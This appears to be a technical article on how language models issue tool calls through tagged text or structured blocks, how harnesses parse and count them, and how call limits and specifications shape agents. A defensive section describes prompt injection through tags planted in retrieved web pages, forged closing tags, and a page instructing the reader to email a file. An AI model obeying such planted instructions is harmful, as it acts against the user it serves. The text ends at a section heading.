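# How language models call external tools through tagged text, and how limits on each tool's use help control agents

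## What a tool call is and where the idea came from

A tool call is a request to run a function, written by a language model in an agreed format. A program outside the model recognises the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Chatbots use tool calls to search the web, query databases and send email, and coding agents use them to edit files and run tests.

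This arrangement follows from what a language model produces, which is text, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in a survey of language models that work with tools, write the process as a probability. Given a prompt $x$, a model with learned parameters $\theta$ assigns an output $y$ of $N$ tokens the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

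where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each new token depends on the prompt, on the output so far and on the parameters, which training has fixed. Today's temperature and the current contents of a customer database appear nowhere in the formula, so the model has no access to them unless someone puts them in the prompt. Writing a token also changes nothing outside the text. A model can write that it has sent an email, and no email leaves. As Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts it in its documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic's *How tool use works*).

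The missing part is ordinary software. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness. This code builds the prompt, processes the model's answer, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the task. Lin and colleagues use the word "scaffold" for much the same thing. A model plus a harness makes an agent, which by the textbook's definition performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next.

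### An everyday example

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in Paris, an example that OpenAI's *Function calling* guide also uses. The developer has written a `get_weather` function that takes a location.

1. The harness sends the model the question, together with a description of `get_weather` and its argument.
2. The model writes a call that names `get_weather` and gives Paris as the location.
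3. The harness runs the function, and a weather service returns 25 degrees Celsius.
4. The harness sends the model everything so far: the description, the question, the call and the result.
5. The model writes a sentence telling the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris.

In this example, `get_weather` is the *tool*, a function outside the model that can run at the model's request. The *environment* is whatever the tool reads or changes. Here it is the weather service's data, but in other applications it is a knowledge base, a game or a whole computer. A *tool call* is a request to use one tool once with given arguments, as in step 2. A *turn* is one model output plus the execution of the calls in it, so steps 2 and 3 make up the first turn and step 5 is the second. The *run* is everything from the user's request to the final answer.

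If one result is not enough, the model writes another call, and the cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps. In most applications, the developer's own code executes the calls. The company that supplies the model can run a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and several rounds of searching and reading may then pass before the developer's program receives a response. Anthropic calls all of those rounds together one "turn", which is a broader sense of the word than the one given above.

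Either way, the model receives the tool's description and results, but never its code. Each call also adds at least one round trip, so Anthropic advises against using tools for tasks the model can do from its training, such as translation or summarising.

### From prompts to training

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three stages: prompting, supervised training on examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer needs a way to score results but doesn't need a worked example of every step.

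The stages overlap more than the scheme suggests, since one of the earliest systems already used both kinds of training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. The model wrote commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The pretrained model did not know the format of these commands, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model on them. The largest model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the second model picked one. Human judges preferred the picked answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning brought a smaller gain than this selection, and no significant gain when combined with it. The harness ended browsing after at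 most 100 actions, including malformed commands, so tool use had limits almost from the start.

In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues showed in *ReAct* that a language model could use tools without being trained to do so. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few written examples that alternated between thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern. To answer questions using Wikipedia, it had three actions: `search` returned the first five sentences of an article, `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given string, and `finish` submitted the answer.

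The scores were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more articles, the method answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for actions without written thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without tools. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim, it scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for actions without written thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without tools. Combining the tool loop with majority votes over tool-free answers did better than either alone. Yao and colleagues stopped each attempt after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because they found that more steps did not help. They also reported that the model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

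Researchers disagree about why the method worked. Yao and colleagues credited the interleaving of thought and action, and reported success rates 34 percentage points above those of specially trained systems on ALFWorld, a text game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the interleaving had little effect, that performance came from examples closely resembling the task, and that even swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. These findings don't undermine the loop of call and result, but they are a reason not to rely on a prompt alone to produce good calls. By 2024 developers were already training models to make tool calls.

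An early way of doing so came from Meta. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, mark up ordinary web text with calls to five tools, among them a calculator and a Wikipedia search. They executed every proposed call and kept only those that made the text after it easier to predict. In their notation, $L_i^+$ is the model's prediction error on the words following position $i$ when it sees the call and its result, and $L_i^-$ is the smaller of two errors, one with no call and one with a call but no result. A call survived if

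$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau_f$. Training on the surviving calls taught the model where a call pays. In one sample the text reaches "Out of 1400 participants, 400", the model writes a calculator call for 400 / 1400, gets 0.29 back and goes on to write "29%".

When the trained model wrote the arrow that precedes a result, the program paused generation, ran the call, inserted the result and let the model continue. On three tests of factual completion, the model beat the best version without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points, and also beat the far larger GPT-3. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input because the model might otherwise keep calling tools and never produce an answer.

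Commercial interfaces followed within months. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had trained to detect when a function was needed and to reply with the arguments in JSON, a standard text format for structured data (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). For example, the model would turn a request to email Anya about coffee into a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. In his blog post *OpenAI*, published the same day, Simon Willison called this effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. OpenAI also warned that untrusted text in a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions, and advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before any action with real-world impact.

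From 2025, reinforcement learning with working tools became central to training models to use tools. OpenAI trained its deep research agent this way, with a browser and a Python code runner, and some of the training tasks had known answers that a program could grade, according to OpenAI's *Deep research* system card. In its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI charted the agent's pass rate on expert-level tasks against the maximum number of tool calls, and commented that the agent did better the more it browsed and thought. Two months later OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a tool as well as how to use it. Among academic groups, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained smaller open models that queried a search engine during training.

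### Common practice in late 2026

None of these systems is current any longer, and OpenAI has deprecated o3 and o4-mini, but the loop they shared is still in use. Developers today rarely write ReAct-style examples or invent a notation for calls. They usually send a list of tool definitions with each request and receive structured calls from a model trained to write them. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a developer who is writing a regular expression to extract a decision from the model's prose should have made that decision a tool call.

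The exchange is still text underneath. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the prompt in a syntax its models learned in training and bills them as input tokens, so long tool lists are expensive. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now offer tool search, which loads a definition only when the model needs it. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* recommends tool search once the definitions exceed about 10,000 tokens.

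Current models often write several calls in one output, and they can also write a program that makes calls. Both matter when counting calls. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, for example, the model writes JavaScript that runs tools in parallel, in loops and conditionally. A call made from inside such a program is a *nested call*.

### Tokens, turns and calls

Developers limit three easily confused quantities: tokens, turns and tool calls. A token limit caps the amount of text. A turn limit caps how many times the model can produce an output and see results, while a tool-call limit caps how many times it can trigger an action outside itself. In ReAct, each step held one action, so a cap on steps also capped calls. Models can now make several calls in parallel in one turn, so a turn limit no longer caps the number of calls.

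In an example on Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* page, the user asks for the weather and the time in San Francisco and New York. The model has two tools, `get_weather` and `get_time`, and can write all four calls in its first output. The harness returns the four results together, and the model answers in its second turn. A developer can turn off parallel calls, which limits the model to one call per output, so the same work takes five turns.

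The token counts also differ, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request. Suppose the definitions and the question take $D$ tokens, and each call and its result together take $r$ tokens. The parallel run uses $D + (D + 4r) = 2D + 4r$ input tokens, while the one-at-a-time run uses $5D + 10r$. The last column below uses $D = 300$ and $r = 60$, and excludes any discount for repeated text.

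| Run | Tool calls | Turns | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four calls in one turn | 4 | 2 | 840 |
| One call per turn | 4 | 5 | 2,100 |

A limit of two turns lets the first run finish but cuts the second off after two calls. A limit of three calls blocks the fourth lookup in both. If the limit is one call to `get_weather`, the user gets both times but only one temperature. Anthropic's sample request also limits output to 1,024 tokens, which would leave room for many more than four short calls but could cut off a long answer that used no tools. Nested calls can raise the number of calls per turn further, since a few lines of JavaScript looping over 200 customer records can make 200 database calls in a single turn.

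Anyone who builds or judges such an agent therefore has to consider how the interface should be written so that the model produces calls the harness can run and can use the results. They also have to consider how many times the agent should be allowed to call each tool in a run.

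## How generated text becomes an executed call

Search-R1, a search agent that Jin and colleagues trained in 2025, is a useful example of how a harness finds and runs a call, because every step happens in visible text and the loop fits on half a page.

### What the model reads first

Before the model writes anything, the harness assembles its input using a *chat template*, a fixed layout that comes with the model. The template combines the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's message and any earlier results into one text, with markers between the parts. The last marker opens the model's turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply.

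Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, put the tool documentation in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The first user message then gives the problem, the open files and a directory listing. It is followed by a single growing message in which the model's reasoning alternates with calls and their results. Because new material goes at the end, the server can reuse its earlier computation, which makes each further call faster and cheaper.

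Search-R1 has a single tool, specified in one sentence of the prompt. Jin and colleagues instruct the model to reason first and, if it lacks some knowledge, to write a query between `<search>` and `</search>`. Results appear between `<information>` and `</information>`, and the model writes its final answer between `<answer>` and `</answer>`. The prompt also contains the sentence "You can search as many times as you want."

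### The loop

In outline, the published algorithm runs as follows. $B$ is the largest number of actions and $b$ is the number used so far.

```
b = 0
while b < B:
    let the model write until </search>, </answer> or the end of its output
    if the new text contains a search:
        run the query and append the results in <information> tags
    else if the new text contains an answer:
        return the whole text and stop
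    else:
        append a message asking for a rethink
    b = b + 1
return the whole text
```

One published trace starts with the question of where the company that distributed the XXXTentacion single "Revenge" is based. With $B = 4$, the run goes like this.

| Pass | $b$ before | The model writes | The harness does | $b$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A search for the distributor of "Revenge" | Appends passages that name Empire Distribution | 1 |
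| 2 | 1 | `<search> Empire Distribution location </search>` | Appends passages that place the company in San Francisco | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | `<answer> San Francisco, California </answer>` | Returns the text | 2 |

In the second pass, the model first writes a sentence reasoning that it has the distributor's name and now needs the location. It then writes the opening tag, three words and the closing tag, and generation stops. The harness sends the three words to the search engine, which returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The harness wraps the passages in information tags and adds them to the text. When generation resumes, the model continues from a text that includes its own query and the results, and it only has to copy the city from the passages.

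### What the counter counts

The counter goes up after every search, including repeats, and after every output that contains neither a search nor an answer. In a trace about a film with the actor Steve Cochran, the model sent the same query twice in a row, which used two actions. An answer ends the run before the counter changes, but the model can write one only in a pass that starts while $b < B$.

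Suppose the developer sets $B = 2$ for the "Revenge" question. The first search raises $b$ to 1 and the second raises it to 2. The loop then ends, with San Francisco in the text and no answer. For a run with $s$ searches and $m$ malformed outputs, the algorithm as printed leaves room for an answer only if

$$s + m + 1 \le B$$

Jin and colleagues set $B$ to 4, which should allow at most three searches, but the traces about Steve Cochran and about the professions of Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow each have four searches followed by an answer. The released code probably explains the difference. Its loop runs up to `max_turns` times, and if the model still hasn't answered, it gets one more output with searching switched off. The condition becomes $s + m \le$ `max_turns`, so a setting of 4 allows four searches and then an answer. If the model writes another search in that last output, the harness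 does not run it, and the run ends without an answer.

This difference of one can mislead people who interpret results. A blog post on retraining the system, *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), takes `max_turns=4` to mean a budget of three searches. Some of the retrained models averaged about four searches, and one model's average peaked at 4.5. The post says this happened because a single turn can contain several search tags. But the released code cuts each output after its first closing search tag and counts at most one search per output. It also counts a search in the extra final output, although it never runs that search. If the experiments used this code unchanged, four searches were within the limit, and an average of 4.5 must include searches that never ran.

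The prompt's statement that searching is unlimited is therefore false under either version of the loop. The prompt includes neither $b$ nor $B$, so the model lacks the information it needs to stop searching and answer in time. Under the printed algorithm, a run that uses its last action to search gets no credit, because the final answer must match the correct one exactly. A developer who reuses this prompt with a hard limit should at least delete that statement and reserve a last output for the answer, as the released code does.

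Other loops have no practical limit unless the developer sets one. The project's sample script for running a trained model runs until the model ends its output. The default maximum is 999,999 turns in the training library documented in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.experience.rollouts*.

### Text tags and special tokens

The printed algorithm compares each new token with `</search>`, as though the tag were a single token. For the Qwen2.5 models that Jin and colleagues trained, the tag is ordinary text split into several tokens. The split can vary because the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) may merge the last bracket with a line break after it. The sample script therefore checks for six versions of the closing tag, with or without a space before it and with zero, one or two line breaks after it.

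Matching text instead of tokens avoids this. Robeyns and colleagues register a call's closing tag as a stop string with the server that runs the model. When generation ends, their harness checks the server's stop reason to see whether the model has finished or made a call. Many servers omit the matched stop string from the text they return, and the harness then has to restore the tag before continuing. In NVIDIA's loop, the environment supplies the stop strings for the next step along with its response, so they can change during a run. Search-R1's training code uses a cruder method, letting the model finish its output and then discarding everything after the first closing tag. This leaves the same text but wastes some tokens.

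The alternative is a *special token*, an entry in the model's vocabulary reserved for marking structure. Chat templates use special tokens to mark the boundaries between messages, and many models trained for tool use also have them for calls. A single token number marks the end of a call, so the harness does not have to check for variants. Text from a user or a web page cannot produce that number as long as the harness encodes the text with special tokens switched off. Some tokenisers leave them on by default and convert the written form of a marker into the special token itself.

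The drawback of special tokens is that a new one means nothing to the model until its training includes many examples of that token. A tag such as `<search>` is made of familiar pieces, so a developer can introduce it in a prompt and quickly change it.

### The same exchange as structured blocks

Commercial interfaces hide the markers from the developer. The provider's software parses the model's output and returns a list of typed blocks. In an example from Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model looks up Claude Shannon's date of birth. The response begins with a text block in which the model says it will search. Next comes a request block with an identifier, the tool's name and the query "claude shannon birth date". The result block has the same identifier and a list of web pages. The last part of the response is the answer, written as text with citations.

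| Part of the exchange | Search-R1 | Claude's web search |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A query between `<search>` tags | A `server_tool_use` block with an identifier, a tool name and an input |
| Result | Passages between `<information>` tags | A `web_search_tool_result` block with the same identifier |
| Failed call | A correction added to the text | A result block with an error code |
| End of the run | A closing `</answer>` tag | The stop reason `end_turn` |

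Search-R1 doesn't need identifiers because it runs one search at a time and the result always comes directly after the query. When a model makes several calls in one output, a result's position doesn't reliably show which call it belongs to, so an identifier links the two.

The stop reason works here as it does in Robeyns and colleagues' harness. `tool_use` means the developer's program has to run a tool, and `pause_turn` means Anthropic has interrupted a long search turn, which continues when the program sends the paused message back. If the model calls web search and one of the developer's own tools together, the search waits until the developer returns the other tool's result. With streaming on, the query arrives in fragments, so the program has to wait for the whole block before treating the query as complete.

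### Malformed calls and missing results

If the model writes an opening search tag but no closing tag, the stop string does not appear, and the model keeps writing until it ends its output or hits the token limit, which in Search-R1 is 500 tokens per output. The log then shows an opening tag with no closing tag and a stop reason other than the stop string.

Harnesses differ in how they handle output without a valid call. Search-R1's adds a correction and counts it as one action. In the printed algorithm, the correction is "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The released code also restates which tags to use for what. The loop in *Multi-Turn Rollout*, from the documentation for the Twinkle training library, ends the run if the output reaches the length limit or contains no tool call. A harness that treats "no call" as "finished" can mistake a garbled call for the final answer and show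 the user raw tags.

If the harness adds a missing closing tag itself, it may execute an incomplete call. This does little harm with a search query, but it can destroy data in a database. Suppose the model is writing a command to delete old orders and reaches the token limit after `DELETE FROM orders`, before the `WHERE` clause that restricts the command to old ones. The repaired call deletes every order in the table.

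Constrained generation prevents most of these errors. *XML Prompting as Grammar-Constrained Interaction* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) describes the method. The developer writes a grammar for valid output, and at each step the server blocks every token that the grammar does not allow. The model then cannot write a closing tag that does not match the opening one. A token limit can still cut the output short, and a query that follows the grammar can still be useless.

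A call with an unknown tool name fails a step later. Robeyns and colleagues' harness reads the name, looks it up among the agent's available tools, and then converts the arguments into a set of named values. A call to `get_wether` fails at the lookup. The harness should return an error that lists the valid names so the model can correct the spelling on its next turn. Search-R1 has no tool names to look up. If its model generates an undefined tag such as `<browse>`, the harness finds neither a search nor an answer and counts the output as malformed.

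Bad arguments pass the lookup, then cause an error inside the tool or no error at all. Search-R1's code accepts an empty pair of search tags as a valid search and sends the empty query to the search engine. Anthropic's tool returns `invalid_tool_input` for a bad query and `query_too_long` for one over the maximum length. Both errors arrive with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a program that checks only the status will miss them. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list and no error. The harness should show the model whether it got an empty list or an error, because only an empty list is evidence that nothing matches the query.

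A model can also invent a result. In its training text, passages follow queries, so a model that keeps generating after its closing tag will probably write its own passages. The transcript then looks normal, and the only sign of the problem is a missing execution in the harness's log. Stopping at the closing tag or discarding whatever follows it prevents this. Neither measure helps if the model skips the search, opens the information tags itself and answers from invented passages. The printed Search-R1 loop would accept such an answer because it stops only at the closing tags for searches and answers. Making the opening `<information>` tag a stop string as well would catch it.

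Blocks make invented results easier to detect, since a result has its own type and the model's output should not contain one. Anthropic also encrypts the content of search results and rejects later requests in which that content is missing or altered. A call can also lack a result if something interrupts the program between the two. *INVALID_CHAT_HISTORY* documents the error that LangChain, a library for building agents, raises in this case.

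### Tags inside results

Neither the developer nor the model wrote the text that a search returns, and it can contain anything, including tags. A web page that explains Search-R1 would contain `<search>` tags, and an attacker could also plant them in a page deliberately. A harness that scans the whole conversation for calls will find these tags and may run the text between them.

Search-R1's printed algorithm avoids this by looking only at the text the model has written in the current pass. The sample script instead decodes the entire conversation, including the prompt, and runs the last complete search it finds. This works as long as the model has just written one. If the model runs out of tokens mid-sentence, the last complete search may be an earlier one, text between search tags in a retrieved page, or even the word "query", which appears between search tags in the prompt's instructions.

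A similar mistake probably explains an odd result in the retraining logs. Some of the models had degenerated until they wrote only rows of exclamation marks, yet the scoring program extracted the answer "and" from them. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* attributes the word to the collapsed models' own output. But the harness had replied to the exclamation marks with its correction message, which contains the phrase "between `<answer>` and `</answer>`". A program that takes whatever it finds between answer tags, no matter who wrote them, will extract exactly that word. The mistake did little damage here because "and" is hardly ever the right answer to a trivia question, but it could do a great deal of damage with a tool that deletes files.

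The remedy is to execute only what the model generated, which requires a record of where each token came from. Reinforcement learning needs the same record, because it should adjust the model only for tokens that the model wrote. *Agent Loop*, part of the documentation for the training library nano-verl, describes this record as a mask with a 1 for each token the model generated and a 0 for each token of a tool's response. A parser that reads only the tokens marked 1 cannot pick up a call from a web page. The harness has to make the record when it appends the result. If it reconstructs the boundaries later from the information tags, and a page contains `</information>`, it will mistake the rest of that page for the model's own writing.

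The model has no access to the mask and reads everything as one continuous text, so a forged closing tag can mislead it even when the parser is safe. The harness should therefore neutralise tags inside a result before wrapping it, for example by replacing each `<` with `&lt;`. It should also shorten a long result before wrapping it. Search-R1's code adds the tags first and then cuts the result to its maximum length, so a long result loses its closing tag and nothing separates the retrieved passage from the model's next sentence.

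An attack can work without tags. A web page can contain an ordinary sentence telling the reader to email a certain file to a certain address. If the model complies, it writes a correctly formatted call with valid arguments itself, and no parser can distinguish that call from one the user wanted. The developer can label search results as untrusted data in the prompt, but the model may still follow the instruction. For an action such as sending email, the harness should still follow OpenAI's 2023 advice and ask the user before it runs the call.

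## Writing the tool specification and choosing the call format

A *tool specification* is the text that describes a tool to the model. The model's input doesn't include the tool's code, so the model has to infer anything the specification leaves out. The *call format* is the notation the model uses to write its requests, such as JSON or Python. A developer can improve a specification at any time, but the best call format depends heavily on the formats the model was trained on.

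### The parts of a specification

Suppose a shop is building a support agent that can look up orders. A developer in a hurry might define the tool like this:

```
{"name": "orders",
 "description": "Gets order data.",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"q":    {"type": "string"},
                  "date": {"type": "string"}}}}
```

This definition is valid, but when a customer called Maria Silva asks whether last week's order has shipped, the model has to guess whether `q` takes her name, her customer number or her whole question. It also has to guess whether `date` is the day of the order or the day of delivery, and whether to write 3 April as 03/04 or 04/03. The definition marks neither argument as required, so a call with no arguments passes validation. If the tool returns nothing, the model may tell Maria that she has no orders when the tool needed her customer number.

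A better specification of the same tool could read as follows:

```
find_orders
Purpose: list one customer's orders, newest first. Changes nothing.
Use it when: the user asks about the status, date or price of an order.
Do not use it: to look up products (find_products)
  or to cancel an order (cancel_order).
Arguments:
  customer_id (string, required): "C" and six digits, such as C204518.
    If you only have a name or email address, call find_customer first.
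  placed_from (string, optional): earliest order date, as YYYY-MM-DD.
  status (string, optional): open, shipped, delivered or cancelled.
Returns: up to 20 orders, each with order_id, placed_on, status, total_eur.
  An empty list means that no order matches.
Errors: unknown_customer (check the number), bad_date (fix the format),
  unavailable (try once more, then tell the user).
Limit: 5 calls per run. Failed calls count.
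```

The name contains a verb and an object, which helps distinguish the tool when an agent has several that deal with orders. The "do not use" line lists what the model can do instead. The entry for `customer_id` gives the exact form of the value and the tool that supplies it. The stated limit has to match the one the harness enforces, which was not the case in Search-R1, where the prompt described searches as unlimited.

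Notes on prerequisites and errors address failures that researchers have observed. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights and share trading, with more than 300 tools in total. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 55% of the tasks, compared with 94% for people using the same tools. One common mistake was to assume that the shopping cart was empty and check out after adding an item, which also bought whatever was already in the cart. A checkout tool's specification could warn that the cart may hold items from an earlier session and name the tool that lists them. GPT-5.1 often gave up after a temporary error and politely explained why it could not continue. It averaged fewer than three successful calls per task, compared with ten for Gemini 3 Flash. Including "try once more" in the error entry adds only a few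 tokens and is worth testing as a way to reduce this problem.

The typed part of a specification also lets the harness check a call before running it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes such a check. The tool must exist, the call must include every required argument, and types and allowed values must match. The check rejects undeclared arguments unless the specification explicitly permits extra ones. The team applied these rules to its training data after its first models often invented tool calls. Some of the examples used to train those models had called undeclared tools or used names that differed from the declared ones. A harness can run the same checks on live calls and return a precise error when a call fails.

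### What the model actually reads

A developer usually sends tool definitions as JSON, but the chat template converts them into the text the model reads. During training, *K2-Horizon* used three layouts for definitions (JSON, XML and Markdown) and three for calls (JSON, XML and XML with types), nine combinations in all, so that the models would learn what a tool does instead of memorising one syntax. For search and general tool-use data, the team also randomised the names of tools and arguments, the order of arguments, the descriptions and the layout of results.

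The team chose Markdown as the default layout for definitions because it used 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on the team's data. XML used 15.2% fewer than JSON. Most of the saving comes from removing braces and quotation marks, so the percentage saved depends on the length of the definition. The smallest definitions shrank by up to 48%, but those over 1,000 tokens shrank by only about 7% because they are mostly description.

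The conversion also introduced a bug. In an airline tool, the `passenger` argument referred to a definition stored elsewhere in the JSON, and the compact layouts left that definition out, so the prompt named the argument without listing its fields. The model sometimes wrote `date_of_birth` where the tool required `dob`, which led to errors and retries. One evaluation used the single-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model writes the right calls with the right arguments. Fixing the bug raised the score from 74.65% to 76.98% across six combinations of definition and call layout.

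A gain of 2.3 points is modest, but the fault would have been easy to mistake for a weakness of the model. Anyone who runs an open model can find such faults by printing and reading the finished prompt. Users of a hosted model can't see the finished prompt, so it is safer to keep definitions flat and avoid references between their parts.

### Loading every tool or retrieving a few

Long tool lists cost money and can distract the model. The alternative is *tool retrieval*, in which the harness or the model searches the full list and loads only the tools that seem relevant. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three prompts. All three describe a call as a JSON object between `<tool>` tags and differ only in the list that follows.

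The first prompt contains every tool. For the second, a small text-similarity model compares the user's request with the tool descriptions, and the harness inserts the 30 or 60 closest matches. The third prompt contains a single tool, `retrieve_tools`, which takes a description of what the language model needs and a number $k$, and returns up to $k$ specifications. The language model can search again whenever it needs something else.

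| Tools in the prompt | Prompt tokens (Gemini) | Gemini 3 Flash solved | Claude Opus 4 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 29,964 | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 30 closest matches | 3,544 | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 60 closest matches | 6,795 | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Only `retrieve_tools` | 334 | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Retrieval did badly because the tools depend on one another. A request to send Anna a message resembles the description of `send_message`, but not the descriptions of the tools that look up her user ID, lift a block on her account or speed up a slow network, and a task may need all of them. With only 30 tools loaded, Gemini's failed calls rose from 0.7 to 6.5 per task. Searching for tools during the task helped Gemini a good deal, but a model cannot search for a tool it does not suspect exists. A better similarity model might recover some of the loss, and so might specifications that list prerequisites,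 like the `customer_id` entry above.

Loading everything costs less than the total token count suggests. A run with eleven calls needs twelve model outputs, and the harness sends the 30,000-token prompt for each one, for a total of about 360,000 tokens. Li and colleagues assume that repeated text costs a tenth of the normal rate. At that rate, the twelve copies cost as much as $1 + 11 \times 0.1 = 2.1$ copies at full price, or about 63,000 tokens, though sending them still takes time.

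A long list of tools distracts some models more than others. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved noticeably fewer ComplexMCP tasks as the list grew past 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 BFCL tasks, adding irrelevant tool definitions until each prompt had 128. Average accuracy with ordinary JSON calls fell by only 2.3 points. In a version where the models had to find the definitions in files, it fell by 32 points.

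For a capable model, it makes sense to load every tool until the cost becomes a problem, and to compare success rates before switching to retrieval. If the list is too long, the developer can group tools that depend on one another and load each group as a whole.

### One call in four notations

Suppose the shop's agent has to add a delivery note to order 8841. The note has two lines and contains quotation marks and an ampersand. In XML-style tags the call could look like this:

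```
<call tool="add_note">
<order_id>8841</order_id>
<text>Ring "Flat B" &amp; wait.
Leave with a neighbour if out.</text>
</call>
```

In JSON:

```
{"name": "add_note",
 "arguments": {"order_id": 8841,
   "text": "Ring \"Flat B\" & wait.\nLeave with a neighbour if out."}}
```

In Python:

```
add_note(order_id=8841,
         text='Ring "Flat B" & wait.\nLeave with a neighbour if out.')
```

In plain language:

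```
Find orders - NO
Add note - YES
Cancel order - NO
Order: 8841
Text: Ring "Flat B" & wait.
Leave with a neighbour if out.
```

The yes/no list follows a format from *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025). The tools in that paper took no arguments, so the last three lines are added here.

A call format can also mix these notations. ComplexMCP uses tags to mark where a call begins and ends, and JSON for the contents. The harness can then find the call by its closing tag and still read numbers, lists and nested fields with a standard parser.

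### Escaping

JSON and XML reserve some characters for their syntax, and the model has to *escape* these characters, which means writing a substitute, when they occur in ordinary text. JSON needs a backslash before a quotation mark and `\n` for a line break. XML needs `&amp;` for an ampersand and `&lt;` for an opening angle bracket. Plain language needs no substitutes, but the parser can't reliably detect where a piece of quoted text ends. If a customer's note contains the line "Cancel order - YES", a parser that treats the line as part of the call will cancel the order.

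Compact notations can have the same weakness. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) cites work on TOON, a token-saving alternative to JSON that drops most quotation marks and brackets. An attacker can write text that a TOON parser reads as new fields.

The problem gets worse when the argument is itself a program, because there is more to escape. In the main experiment by Patel and colleagues, models wrote a Python script instead of separate JSON calls. Each tool appeared as a Python function with typed arguments, and the model passed its script to a shell command, which was itself an argument of a tool call. The prompt asked for real line breaks in the script, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote the two characters `\n` between statements instead, and Python rejected the script. On 309 BFCL tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 81.9% with JSON to 55.0% with code, GPT-4.1's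 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 79.3% to 55.0%.

This fault determines which format scores higher on average. Over all 14 models, JSON scored 78.6% and code 77.0%. Without the three models that mishandled line breaks, JSON scored 78.0% and code 82.3%. The paper describes this as a difference between model generations, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, has the fault, while GPT-5-nano, which is smaller and seven months older, does not. Developers should therefore test the model they plan to use with a script of several lines, including text containing quotation marks and an apostrophe. A code runner that accepts the script directly, without a shell command around it, removes one layer of escaping.

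### Token cost

Compact notations save tokens by stating the field names of repeated records once. JSON repeats `order_id` and `status` for every order in a list. TOON writes the names in a header and then one row per order:

```
orders[2]{order_id,status}:
  8841,shipped
  8850,open
```

TRON, another such notation, defines a class and then fills it in:

```
class A: order_id,status

[A(8841,"shipped"),A(8850,"open")]
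```

Kutschka and Geiger tested TOON and TRON on four sets of tool-use tasks. They used four open models with 17 to 32 billion active parameters, and ran one, Qwen3-32B, with and without written reasoning. When the definitions and results used the new notation but the models still wrote their calls in JSON, TOON cut total tokens by 2 to 18% and TRON by up to 27%, averaged over the four sets. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 9 points with TOON. With TRON, the change ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14.

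These averages include some large losses. On BFCL, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 88.8% with JSON to 52.7% with TOON. Qwen3-32B fell from 93.3% to 63.1% without reasoning, but only from 93.0% to 90.2% with it. TRON, in turn, saves tokens only when there is enough repetition. BFCL tasks offer only a few tools each, so TRON's class definitions were longer than the text they replaced, and some models used up to 21% more tokens.

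When the models also had to write calls in the new notation, much of the saving disappeared. A call that the harness cannot parse leads to another turn, in which the harness resends the conversation and the model reasons again. Two or three such turns can cancel out all the tokens saved in the run. Qwen3-32B with reasoning used 8% more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and 11% more with TRON. Tokens per finished task are therefore a better measure than tokens per call.

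### Parallel calls and chains

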